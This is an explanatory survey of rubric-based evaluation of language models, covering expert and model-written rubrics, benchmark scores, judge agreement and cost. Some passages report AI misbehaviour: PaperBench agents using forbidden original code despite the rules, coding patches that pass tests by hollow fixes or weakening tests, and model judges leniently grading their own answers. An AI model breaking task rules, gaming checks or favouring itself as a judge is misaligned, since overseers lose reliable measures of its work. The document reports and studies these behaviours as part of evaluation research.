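Papers define "expert" very differently. Akyürek and colleagues required a law degree for the legal tasks, and a master's degree, a professional finance qualification or six years of experience for the financial ones. For ProfBench, whose tasks call for long reports in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, Wang and colleagues tested candidates on their field and their attention to detail, and limited each person to five tasks. In *ResearchRubrics*, an expert is someone with a strong background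 in science or engineering who is good at designing tasks, though not necessarily a specialist in the topic. That may be enough for consumer questions, but a non-specialist would probably not notice when a report leaves out something a specialist would expect.

PRBench's rules for writing criteria are a good checklist. Each criterion should be correct, cover one thing, leave little room for opinion and include everything the judge needs to know. The criteria should not overlap, and together they should describe a perfect answer. Negative criteria describe the fault itself. For example, a criterion can deduct points if the reply discusses a section of the tax code that is irrelevant to the question. Wang and colleagues also had the writer of each criterion justify it in writing, and they made the criteria so self-contained that the judge never sees the original question.

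The wording of criteria also affects how often judges agree with people. *ResearchRubrics* found that adding short examples to a criterion raised agreement by one to three points with yes/no grading. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by 19 to 22 points. The researchers think the rewriting changed what the criteria meant, which would mean that the judge and the people were grading against different criteria.

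Some benchmarks have other people check the rubrics that an expert writes. In PRBench, a second professional edits each draft, and someone other than the author later reviews every criterion. Each rubric in *ResearchRubrics* had an author, a reviewer who sent drafts back until they were satisfactory, and a third person who made final changes. Wang and colleagues report that reviewers marked 41.4% of their criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

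**Weight.** PRBench assigns each criterion one of six levels, from critically important to critically detrimental, and then a number within that level. Critically important criteria get 8 to 10 points, and optional details get 1 to 3. Akyürek and colleagues say choosing the level first makes the weights more consistent. *ResearchRubrics* uses a scale from −5 to 5, and the two highest weights mark mandatory criteria.

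The draft rubric then needs a pilot, in which graders apply it to real answers. This shows which criteria graders interpret differently and which ones every answer meets. ProfBench graded replies from three models against its own criteria and gave a brief reason for each verdict.

**Bad criteria should be retired.** A criterion that every answer meets cannot help to rank models, though it may be worth keeping as a safety check. One that no answer meets should be reviewed, because it may be demanding or wrong. PRBench's "Hard" subset consists of the 550 tasks with the lowest average scores across the tested models, so it favours faulty rubrics as well as difficult questions. Criteria also go out of date. PRBench's questions cover 114 countries and territories, and a change of law in any of them could make a correct criterion wrong.

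### Size and scores

OpenAI's *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of a machine learning paper without the original code. The researchers wrote each rubric with an author of the paper being reproduced. The table compares PaperBench with the other benchmarks. All the scores are from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Criteria | Who wrote them | Main judge | Best score |
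|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 5,000 | 48,562 | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | 67.2% (GPT-5) |
| PRBench | 1,100 | 19,356 | Lawyers and finance professionals | o4-mini | 51% in finance, 50% in law (GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro) |
| *ResearchRubrics* | 101 | 2,593 | People with a science or engineering background | Three models compared | 67.7% (Gemini Deep Research) |
| ProfBench | 80 | About 2,450 | Scientists and business professionals | GPT-OSS-120B | 65.9% (GPT-5) |
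| PaperBench | 20 | 8,316 | Researchers, with an author of each paper | o3-mini | 26.0% (o1, in a 36-hour run) |

HealthBench has many short rubrics, while PaperBench has a few long ones, averaging over 400 criteria per task. Adding tasks to a benchmark widens its coverage of a field, and adding criteria to each task gives a more detailed assessment of each answer.

The percentages are not comparable across rows. A rubric's author can lower every score by adding optional details that few answers mention, so GPT-5's similar scores on ProfBench and HealthBench do not establish that the two are about equally difficult, although Wang and colleagues interpret them that way. Grading rules also affect the scores. Gemini Deep Research scores 67.7% with half credit for partly satisfied criteria and 61.5% without it.

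### PaperBench's tree of sub-tasks

A flat list becomes unwieldy when a task has hundreds of parts, so PaperBench arranges its criteria as a tree. The top node is the requirement that the agent has reproduced the paper's main contributions. Each contribution has its own node below that, which is divided into smaller and smaller requirements. Starace and colleagues stopped dividing when an expert who knew the paper could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The judge grades only these smallest requirements, called leaves, and every other node's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it.

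Suppose a paper proposes a training method and reports one experiment. The rubric could give the method a weight of 1 and the experiment a weight of 3. The experiment might end in three leaves:

- The code for it exists (weight 1).
- The code runs (weight 1).
- The result matches the paper's (weight 2).

An agent that implements the method and runs the experiment, but gets the wrong result, scores (1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5 on the experiment. Its total is (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.625.

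The leaves in this example are the types of requirement that PaperBench uses. Matching results would be enough to show that an agent had reproduced a paper, but most agents would score close to zero if the rubric graded only that, so the other leaves give credit for progress. To check them, the developers run the agent's code on a fresh machine, so the agent cannot earn points for results that it typed into a file.

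A tree also keeps a sub-task's weight the same however many leaves it has. Lists commonly give sub-tasks unintended weights. If an author writes eight equally weighted checks for one sub-task and two for another, the first counts four times as much.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest score at launch, 21.0%, while o1 scored 13.2%. When Starace and colleagues stopped the agents from ending their work early and told them to proceed in small steps, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%. The ranking therefore depended on the instructions, even with a detailed rubric. o1's average rose to 26.0% when it had 36 hours instead of 12. On three of the papers, o1 reached 26.6%, while the best attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning reached 41.4% after 48 hours.

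### What a total score hides

Because every PRBench criterion has a category, Akyürek and colleagues found that models were better at following instructions and giving practical advice than at showing how they had reached their conclusions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was outside the top four overall but did remarkably well at following instructions. A lawyer who has to check a model's reasoning before relying on it would learn little from the total score about how well the model explains that reasoning.

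An algorithm then grouped the criteria by the skill they required. On a group about corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 met 64% of the criteria and Grok 4 met 16%. Such gaps suggest where models may differ in skill, but the researchers chose them as examples, and among many small groups a few will show large gaps by chance. A company choosing a model for tax work should check whether the gap holds on new questions.

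ProfBench shows a similar spread between fields. GPT-5 scored 80.0% on consulting and 49.3% on physics. The best open-weight models were less than a point behind the best proprietary ones in physics but 15 points behind in finance. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers of open models have concentrated on mathematics and code, which require an approach similar to the one needed for physics.

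*ResearchRubrics* separates what users ask for from what an informed person would expect anyway, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Failures to meet these unstated expectations and failures to connect information from different sources together made up 45 to 50% of all failures. Most of the unstated expectations that reports missed were optional. Because some criteria are mandatory and others optional, a score of 60% can describe an adequate report that lacks refinement or a polished one that lacks something essential. Reporting scores on mandatory criteria separately would show a buyer which it is.

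### How far experts agree

Experts can agree that a criterion belongs in a rubric and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. In PRBench, experts who had not written the task judged 93.9% of the criteria to be justified, but when two experts graded the same replies to 101 tasks, their verdicts agreed with a kappa of only 0.589. Requiring objective criteria evidently does not remove disagreement about how to apply them.

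The model judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini, which had a kappa of 0.603 with the experts, because it was cheap. Macro F1 was 0.813 between experts and 0.801 for o4-mini, and the researchers note that both exceed the values reported for HealthBench. These results justify using o4-mini in place of a second expert, but matching the experts is not a very demanding standard because they agree only moderately with each other.

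ProfBench's experts agreed much more closely. Two more specialists in the same field redid 1,127 of the verdicts, with a kappa of 0.912. This may be because many ProfBench criteria are about whether a report states a particular fact. That leaves less room for interpretation than whether a reply has defined a point of failure "everywhere", as in the liquidity rubric. Different people graded different material in the two cases, so the figures can't be used to decide which rubric is better.

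The 93.9% probably also overstates how similar two experts' standards are. *ResearchRubrics* warns that people who review criteria written by a model may be anchored by the draft. The same could happen with a colleague's draft, because a reviewer can easily accept reasonable criteria without noticing that others are missing. A better test of coverage would be to have two experts independently write rubrics for the same question and then compare the rubrics.

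### Comparing whole deliverables instead

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, has experts judge work without a rubric. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and are based on the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. The deliverables are documents, spreadsheets, presentations and other files, and a task takes a professional seven hours on average. Another expert in the same occupation sees the request and unlabelled deliverables from a model and a person, then ranks them. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its deliverables judged as good as the human one or better.

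The method suits work whose quality depends partly on layout and style, which are hard to list in advance. It also has no maximum score. If models start to win nearly every comparison, the developers can replace the human deliverable with one from a stronger model.

Experts also disagreed when making holistic choices, agreeing with each other in 71% of comparisons. A trained automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

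Comparisons can still show why a model loses if experts explain their choices. The researchers grouped these explanations and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow instructions.

### What expert rubrics cost

Writing the criteria takes the most work. *ResearchRubrics* took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per question and just over an hour per criterion. Each ProfBench task took its writers 10 to 20 hours, including grading three replies, so the 80 tasks took 800 to 1,600 hours, not counting the reviewers' time. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval. Starace and colleagues also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics of the quality they wanted.

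Using a finished rubric is much cheaper than writing one. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one PaperBench submission, while the o3-mini judge grades it for about $66. Producing the submission costs more than that, roughly $400 per paper for a 12-hour run with o1, or $8,000 for the whole benchmark. A reduced version that checks only the code, without running it, lowers the cost of grading to about $10 per paper, but its scores correlate only weakly with the full version's.

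Wang and colleagues put the cost of one HealthBench run with o3 at up to $300, compared with $48 for ProfBench. They also found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, matched Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge on a measure that combines agreement with people and fairness between models. Grading the same replies cost $0.70 with GPT-OSS-120B and $41.46 with Gemini.

GDPval needs new expert comparisons for every model it tests. It collected nine per task on 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and each took over an hour on average. Even if experts saved time by ranking several deliverables at once, testing a few models could easily take more expert time than writing all of *ResearchRubrics*. A team may prefer comparisons for testing one important release, but it has good reason to have experts write a rubric if it grades a new version every week.

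### Gaps in coverage and leaked criteria

A rubric's coverage depends on who writes it, and some benchmarks have few rubric writers. ProfBench had 38 for four fields, so roughly ten people decided what a good physics answer should contain. Its limit of five tasks per person prevents one writer from dominating, but the rubrics still miss views that nobody in the group holds. PRBench has far more writers and covers many countries, but all its questions are in English.

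Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. In *ResearchRubrics*, the correlation between a report's length and its score was between 0.24 and 0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI systems. The researchers attribute this mainly to the information in longer reports, but acknowledge that confirming this would require varying length while keeping the content the same. Wang and colleagues came closer to such an experiment by changing GPT-5's verbosity setting, and length made little difference to its score. Replies about 31% shorter than usual scored 3 points lower, and replies about 32% longer scored 1 point higher.

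Other researchers need published criteria to find errors and repeat the results, but a model may later encounter the criteria in its training data and learn what to say without learning the subject. Developers may also train on them deliberately; Akyürek and colleagues released PRBench partly for research on reward models. A model's score on public tasks is weak evidence of its ability if it has trained on them.

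The usual defence against contamination is to keep some tasks private. PRBench has a hidden set for detecting it, and Wang and colleagues withheld half of ProfBench. If the two halves are equally difficult, a model that does much better on the public half has probably seen the public criteria. However, outsiders cannot check the private criteria for mistakes, so they have to trust the developer's review.

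PaperBench hides the rubric from the agent, but the agent can browse the web, where most of the papers' original code is available. The rules prohibit using this code, and a program searches the agents' logs for forbidden addresses. Starace and colleagues found 10 violations in 646 runs and gave those submissions a score of 0. The program cannot detect code that a model remembers from training. The researchers thought such memorization was unlikely in models from early 2025 because the papers were recent, but expected it to become a problem with later models.

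## Rubrics written by language models

*ResearchRubrics* needed 28 hours of work per question. At that rate, rubrics for 110,000 questions would take about three million hours, so developers who need rubrics on that scale have a language model write them. Their methods differ mainly in what the model receives before it writes a rubric. For each method, the table gives an invented example of a criterion it could produce for the question about ibuprofen and lisinopril.

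| What the model sees | Possible criterion |
|---|---|
| The question alone | Explains whether the two drugs interact |
| The question and a reference answer that mentions the kidneys | States that the two drugs together can harm the kidneys |
| The question, a good reply, and a worse one that says to stop the lisinopril | Avoids telling the user to stop the lisinopril |
| The question and the user's medical record, which lists kidney disease | Says that the user's kidney disease makes daily ibuprofen riskier |

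### From the question or a reference answer

The simplest method has one step. The developer gives the model the question and asks for a list of criteria, usually with rules about their form, such as one requirement per item. TICK makes its checklists this way. The rubric then depends on the model's own knowledge of what a good answer contains, so if the model omits the kidneys, the rubric will lack them. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics written from the question alone tend to be generic. It therefore searches for similar questions that already have expert rubrics and gives those to the model as examples. The resulting rubrics were better but still fell short of human ones.

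When a rubric is based on a reference answer, a person or a strong model first answers the question, and then a model turns the content of that answer into criteria. A reference that warns about the kidneys, suggests acetaminophen and refers the user to a pharmacist would give three criteria. Gunjal and colleagues wrote rubrics this way and found that the references helped in training. However, the model may also turn incidental features of the reference into requirements, so that a good answer organized differently loses points.

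According to *SoK*, generated rubrics have so far been worse than expert ones, but the comparisons used rubrics written without a reference solution. Nobody has yet shown whether a reference solution or expert review would make generated rubrics as good at an acceptable cost.

### From a preferred and a rejected answer

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, start from pairs of answers in which one is labelled as better:

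1. A model receives the question, both answers and the label.
2. It writes "hard rules", which are requirements stated in the question, such as a word limit, and "principles", which are general qualities that explain why one answer is better.
3. The same model then receives the rubric and the two answers without the label, and picks a winner. The researchers keep the rubric only if the choice matches the label.

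Suppose the better of two replies about ibuprofen names acetaminophen, while the worse one only says to "take something else". The model could write the criterion "names a specific alternative". If the better reply is also longer, the model could instead write "explains the matter in detail". Both criteria would pass the check because they pick the better reply, so one pair isn't enough to tell which reason is right. Even a rubric that led to random choices would pass half the time.

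For the science and medical questions, the labels came from existing reward models rather than people. These reward models ranked answers written by several models. The criteria for those questions therefore explain the reward models' preferences, including any superficial ones.

Liu and colleagues used the filtered rubrics to train two models based on Qwen3-8B. One writes a rubric from the question alone, and the other uses it to pick the better of two answers. Together they form a reward model, Rubric-RM-8B, which averaged 70.1% accuracy on eight benchmarks, 8.4 percentage points above the best baseline of similar size. Qwen3-8B without this training scored 57.7% when it wrote a rubric before judging, which suggests that the training mattered more than the rubric format. A competing reward model with 14 billion parameters scored slightly higher than Rubric-RM-8B, at 71.7%.

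### From the code around a task

A bug fix is hard to grade without knowing the software. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) therefore have an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the description of the bug, search the project's code repository and open the relevant files before it writes any criteria. The agent then writes weighted criteria in four groups: whether the edits are no larger than necessary, whether they do what the description asks, whether they avoid cheating (such as weakening the project's tests), and whether the code should run as intended. A judge, GPT-5, grades each proposed fix against these criteria without running the code.

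In one of the paper's examples, a model that had not seen the repository wrote a criterion requiring a change to whichever file generated the HTML for a certain feature. After searching the code, the agent named the class and the file, which makes the criterion much easier to check.

The researchers tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems with hidden tests. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B attempted each problem 16 times, and each method in the table chose one of the 16 patches.

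| How the patch was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 39.6% |
| By tests that an agent wrote | 49.0% |
| By similarity to a patch that an agent wrote | 49.6% |
| By a judge without a rubric | 50.2% |
| By an agentic rubric | 54.2% |
| By a perfect chooser | 65.6% |

The agentic rubric achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over random choice. It cost about $0.29 per problem, compared with $0.52 for agent-written tests, including grading all 16 patches.

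Reading the repository may not explain most of this result. When Sonnet wrote the rubric from the description alone, the score fell by only 1.4 points, which is less than the uncertainty of about 2.2 points that the paper reports for the 54.2%. On patches by a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, the same change lowered the score by 4.0 points, which made the judge slightly worse with the rubric than without one.

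Raghavendra and colleagues also report that rubric scores for the Qwen3-32B patches predict the hidden test results with a ROC-AUC of 0.886. This means that if we randomly pick one patch that passed the tests and one that failed, the passing patch has the higher rubric score about 89% of the time.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed and announced in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, rates the benchmark as flawed. The comparison between methods is more reliable than the percentages, because every method chose from the same patches and was scored with the same tests. But Sonnet may have memorized some of the original fixes, which would have helped it write the criteria.

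Tests can also be too lenient. Users of the plotting library Matplotlib reported a crash when saving certain figures, because one part of the program called another without a component it needed. One patch returned an empty box whenever the component was missing, which passed every test but scored low on the rubric. Across patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, 54% of the failed criteria identified plausible problems, such as an unfixed root cause, and 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or otherwise unhelpful. GPT-5 classified these criteria and had also given the original verdicts, so a human reviewer might classify them differently.

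### RubricHub's three stages

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, combine several of these ideas on a much larger scale. They collected about 110,000 questions on medicine, science, writing, instruction following and general chat, and produced a rubric for each in three stages:

1. A model sees the question, a reference answer and a set of rules for good criteria, and drafts a rubric.
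2. Other models do the same, among them GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and a model merges the drafts.
3. A model compares two of the highest-scoring answers and adds stricter criteria that are meant to separate them.

The third stage is meant to keep good answers from meeting every criterion. In the paper's example, a check that code is correct becomes a check that it handles a particular edge case efficiently. The finished rubrics average over 30 criteria for medical and writing questions. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, scores about 0.6 on them, and Li and colleagues conclude that the rubrics leave models plenty of room to improve.

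A low score can also come from arbitrary demands, and one of the paper's sample rubrics contains several. A patient who had ankle surgery some time ago asks why one foot turns red when it is on the floor. The rubric has 30 criteria worth 228 points. Naming the most likely cause earns 10 points, and so does using and defining the exact phrase "dependent rubor". Ending with a disclaimer that contains the words "I am an AI assistant" earns 8, and a section headed "What to Expect Next" earns 7. The last five criteria all prescribe wording or layout and are worth 42 points, or 18% of the total. The model seems to have turned features of particular answers into requirements.

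The sample also has two criteria about warning signs and two about blood pooling in the foot. The merging prompt tells the model to combine criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, which preserves detail but can count one point twice.

### Qwen3-14B and GPT-5 on HealthBench

Li and colleagues used the rubrics to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a model trained to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. For the first stage, GPT-5.1 wrote six answers to each question, and the researchers kept the best one if it scored above 0.6 on the rubric. Qwen learned to imitate 30,000 such answers. In the second stage, the researchers trained it with reinforcement learning, using GPT-OSS-120B to score its answers against the rubrics and the scores as the reward.

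| Model | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 22.8 |
| Official Qwen3-14B assistant, without extended reasoning | 46.7 |
| Base model after imitation only | 44.4 |
| Base model after reinforcement learning only | 66.2 |
| Base model after both | 69.3 |
| GPT-5 | 67.2 |

The rise from 22.8 to 69.3 includes what the model gained by learning to answer questions at all, so the official assistant is a fairer baseline. The improvement over it is 22.6 points, which is still large. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria, so the gain extends beyond the kind of rubric the model trained on.

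The lead over GPT-5 is much less certain. Li and colleagues took GPT-5's score from published reports but ran the test on their own model. They say they followed HealthBench's official protocol, for which OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as the judge, but do not name the judge they used. A judge that gives slightly higher scores could account for the 2.1-point lead.

The researchers also ran reinforcement learning separately for each subject, so the model that scored 69.3 is a medical specialist, while GPT-5 is a general model. The medical model beat GPT-5 on a second medical benchmark, LLMEval-Med, by 83.2 to 80.0. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers, the version trained for science scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7. Training on generated rubrics evidently taught a small model to write thorough medical answers, but these results don't show that it gave the model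 the knowledge of a much larger one.

The elaborate procedure accounted for only 5.3 of the 43.4 points gained with reinforcement learning alone. Rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote in a single step raised the score by 38.1 points, to 60.9. Adding the reference answers and design rules brought it to 63.8, pooling rubrics from several models to 65.0, and adding the stricter criteria to 66.2. But the quality of a rubric clearly matters. The model scored 47.7 when the researchers trained it on the questions and rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues, and 62.1 when they used new RubricHub rubrics for the same questions.

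### How far generated rubrics fall short of human ones

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, ACL 2026) tests generated rubrics more directly than a rise in benchmark scores does. It uses 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had already chosen the better one. For each question, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their lists. Models then judged the pairs without a rubric, with a rubric they had written from the question alone, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge agreed with the human choice, where guessing would give 50%.

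| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

The seven judges tested scored 22 to 28 points higher with the human rubric than with their own. Extra computation did not help. GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with 32 generated rubrics than with four, and rounds of revision made little difference. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

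A generated rubric can reverse a verdict. In one example, a user asks for Java code that converts every possible SQL query into a query for MongoDB, a different kind of database. This is not realistic, and the human rubric requires the answer to say so. The generated rubric assumes the request is feasible and requires particular programming tools that the user never mentioned. An answer that explains the problem and handles a limited set of queries wins under the human rubric but loses under the generated one for being incomplete. The same weakness probably explains why judges with generated rubrics were right in only 25 to 39% of pairs on safety questions. Those rubrics often left out that the model should refuse.

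Zhang and colleagues also matched the generated criteria with the human ones individually. Depending on the method, the generated rubrics contained 26 to 54% of the human criteria, and 54 to 76% of the generated criteria matched no human one. The paper calls these criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, because a criterion can be reasonable even if the annotators left it out.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary questions. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs of answers that would mislead a judge, for instance because the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so some judges without a rubric did worse than chance. The experiment also doesn't show how well models write rubrics when given a reference answer or a pair of answers.

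Another way to compare two rubrics is to score the same answers with both. *Rubricon* (2026) does this on four sets of expert rubrics and measures how similar the resulting rankings are. Rubrics with different criteria can still produce similar rankings, because an answer that is good in one respect is often good in others. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) therefore edits answers to satisfy or violate one of the two rubrics. If someone deletes the kidney warning from a reply and only the expert rubric's score falls, the generated rubric has no criterion for that warning.

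### Putting single criteria on trial

Some generated criteria sound sensible but do not make answers better. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) show that models are bad at spotting these criteria by reading the rubric. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to rubrics from three benchmarks and asked a model which version was better. On the HealthBench rubrics, DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked the original only 40% of the time. It was right 91% of the time when it instead compared answers written to satisfy each version. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved from 15% to 76%.

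Their method therefore builds a rubric one criterion at a time and tests each addition on answers. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, the rubric already requires the answer 29, and a model proposes the criterion "check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps". The test has two parts:

1. A model writes an answer that meets the new criterion, then edits it as little as possible so that it no longer does. Here the edit removes both steps and leaves only "Answer: (C)". A judge prefers the original, so the criterion seems useful.
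2. A model writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3". It then edits this answer to include two steps. The judge finds both versions equally good, so the criterion is unnecessary.

The rubric gains a criterion only if, in both parts of the test, the judge prefers the answer that meets it. With the first part alone, almost any criterion could pass, because deleting content usually makes an answer worse.

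The ideal test would be to train a model on each version of the rubric and compare the results, but this is too expensive. Yang and colleagues instead estimate the value of a rubric r for a question x as

average of g(x, y) over the answers y that satisfy r

where y comes from the model before training and g measures quality. They prove that this equals the average quality after training, if training produces a model that always satisfies the rubric and otherwise changes as little as possible. Real training rarely comes that close to the ideal. It can also lead a model to satisfy criteria in ways that its earlier answers never did, which this estimate would miss.

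### When the judge prefers the model's writing

In *Rubrics on Trial*, a language model decides which answer is better, so the rubric reflects that model's preferences. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a study from Meta, shows how far a model's preferences can be from an expert's. It compared sections of research papers written by experts with versions written by models, and a judge with a standard rubric preferred the models' versions. Training a model on those scores would teach it to write more like those versions.

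Their remedy, called expert-aligned rubrics, assumes that the expert's text is better and looks for criteria that agree:

1. Split a piece of expert writing into an opening and its continuation.
2. Have the current model write its own continuation from the same opening.
3. Train a rubric writer to produce criteria that score the expert's continuation as far above the model's as possible.
4. Train the model on these rubrics with reinforcement learning, then return to step 2.

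The process ends when the rubric writer can no longer find a difference. The paper compares this process to a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce imitations that another cannot distinguish from real data. Each round needs new rubrics because the model's faults change as it learns.

This method also derives rubrics from preferred and rejected answers, but the labels depend on who wrote the text rather than on a judge's taste. It has the same weakness as OpenRubrics. Expert writing may differ from a model's in the strength of its argument, but also in citation style or sentence length, and criteria about any of these would widen the gap in scores. A model could then learn to imitate a researcher's style without learning to reason better.

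Only human readers can tell whether that has happened, and the study reportedly collected just 38 human judgements, 18 of them from the papers' own authors. If the judgements were independent, one side would need to win at least 26 of the 38 to make chance an unlikely explanation. The authors know the subject best, but they are hardly neutral when one of the texts is their own.

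## Judging each criterion and combining the verdicts

Whether an expert or a model wrote the rubric, a judge has to decide if a reply meets each criterion, and a formula has to turn those decisions into a score. Both steps can go wrong. The judge may credit a reply for a kidney warning it doesn't contain. Even if every verdict is correct, the formula may give a high score to a reply that could hurt someone.

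### Measuring a judge's mistakes

Researchers usually test a judge by having people give verdicts on the same criteria. The table shows an invented comparison of 100 verdicts.

| | Judge says met | Judge says not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say met | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| People say not met | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The judge agrees with people on 88 of the 100 verdicts. Two of its 12 mistakes are false negatives, where it denies credit that the answer deserves. The other ten are false positives, where it gives credit for something the answer lacks. The judge therefore passes half of the 20 criteria that people marked as failed. Its overall agreement is still high because people marked the other 80 as met, and a judge that always said "met" would agree with them on all 80.

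Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.88, and p_e is the agreement expected if both sides gave verdicts at random in the same proportions. People said "met" 80% of the time and the judge 88%, so p_e is 0.80 × 0.88 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.728, and kappa is 0.56. The judge that always says "met" has a kappa of 0.

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". For each verdict, F1 is 2a / (2a + b), where a is the number of times both sides gave that verdict and b is the number of times only one did. Here F1 is 0.93 for "met" and 0.63 for "not met", so macro F1 is 0.78. Balanced accuracy averages the share of met criteria that the judge passes (97.5%) and the share of failed criteria that it fails (50%), which gives 74%.

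Raw agreement and kappa can rank two judges differently. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.76 on 664 verdicts, with two of the paper's authors as the human graders. The invented judge has almost the same raw agreement but a much lower kappa, because chance alone would produce more of that agreement. In *Autorubric*, two model judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts about research reports, with a kappa of 0.53.

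Mistakes also shrink the differences between answers. Suppose all criteria have equal weight and an answer truly meets a share S of them. If the judge passes a share t of met criteria and a share f of failed ones, the answer's average score is

t · S + f · (1 − S)

With the invented judge, t is 0.975 and f is 0.5. An answer that deserves 0.8 gets 0.88 and one that deserves 0.6 gets 0.79, so the gap between them shrinks by more than half. The better answer still scores higher on average if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on both.

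### One call per criterion or one for the whole rubric

A judge can read the whole rubric and return all its verdicts in a single call, or it can judge each criterion in a separate call. In a single call, the judge may overlook a criterion, or its opinion on one may affect its verdict on the next, which psychologists call a halo effect in human raters. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that scores also shift with the order in which a prompt lists the criteria, a problem that separate calls avoid.

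*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both procedures on criteria about whether a reply follows instructions, with and without requiring the judge to give reasons before its verdict. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, verdicts only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole rubric, reasons first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| One criterion per call, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
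| One criterion per call, reasons first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

Judging each criterion in a separate call added 7 to 12 points, and giving reasons added 7 to 9. But the way Pan and colleagues built the benchmark favours separate calls. They had four strong judges read each whole rubric and threw out every criterion on which all four agreed. The same judges then judged the remaining criteria one at a time. Where they now agreed, their verdict became the correct answer. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, settled the other cases or dropped them. The benchmark therefore contains only criteria the judges disagreed on when they read the whole rubric, and its answers come from judging criteria one at a time. People agreed with those answers 85.0% of the time in a sample of 160, with a kappa of 0.70.

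The difference is probably smaller on ordinary criteria. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared the two procedures on school essays that people had scored on five traits. It measured agreement with the human scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two graders put every pair of essays in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. On a set of argumentative essays, separate calls did better for four of the five traits with both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, but never by more than 0.05.

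Separate calls also make different judges more consistent with each other. Pan and colleagues had three models grade the same replies from a small Qwen model. When the judges graded the whole rubric in one call without giving reasons, GPT-5.1 found that the replies met 55% of the criteria and GPT-4o found 80%. With separate calls and reasons, the three judges' scores ranged from 62% to 74%. That range is still too wide to compare scores from different judges, even with the same rubric.

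A rubric with ten criteria needs ten calls, but Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report that cost rises far less than the number of calls. *Autorubric*, an earlier project of theirs, runs the calls in parallel and uses prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse its processing of text that several prompts share.

### Judges that favour their own answers

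A lenient judge does less harm to a ranking if it is equally lenient with everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges are more lenient with their own answers when they grade with yes/no criteria. Twelve models both wrote answers and judged them. For each judge, the researchers looked only at failed criteria and calculated

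ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share for unrelated models

A ratio of 1.5 means that the judge is 50% more likely to pass a failed criterion when the answer is its own. If it wrongly passes 20% of other models' failed criteria, it wrongly passes 30% of its own. For an answer that truly fails 40% of equally weighted criteria, the extra leniency adds 0.4 × 0.10 to the score, or 4 points out of 100.

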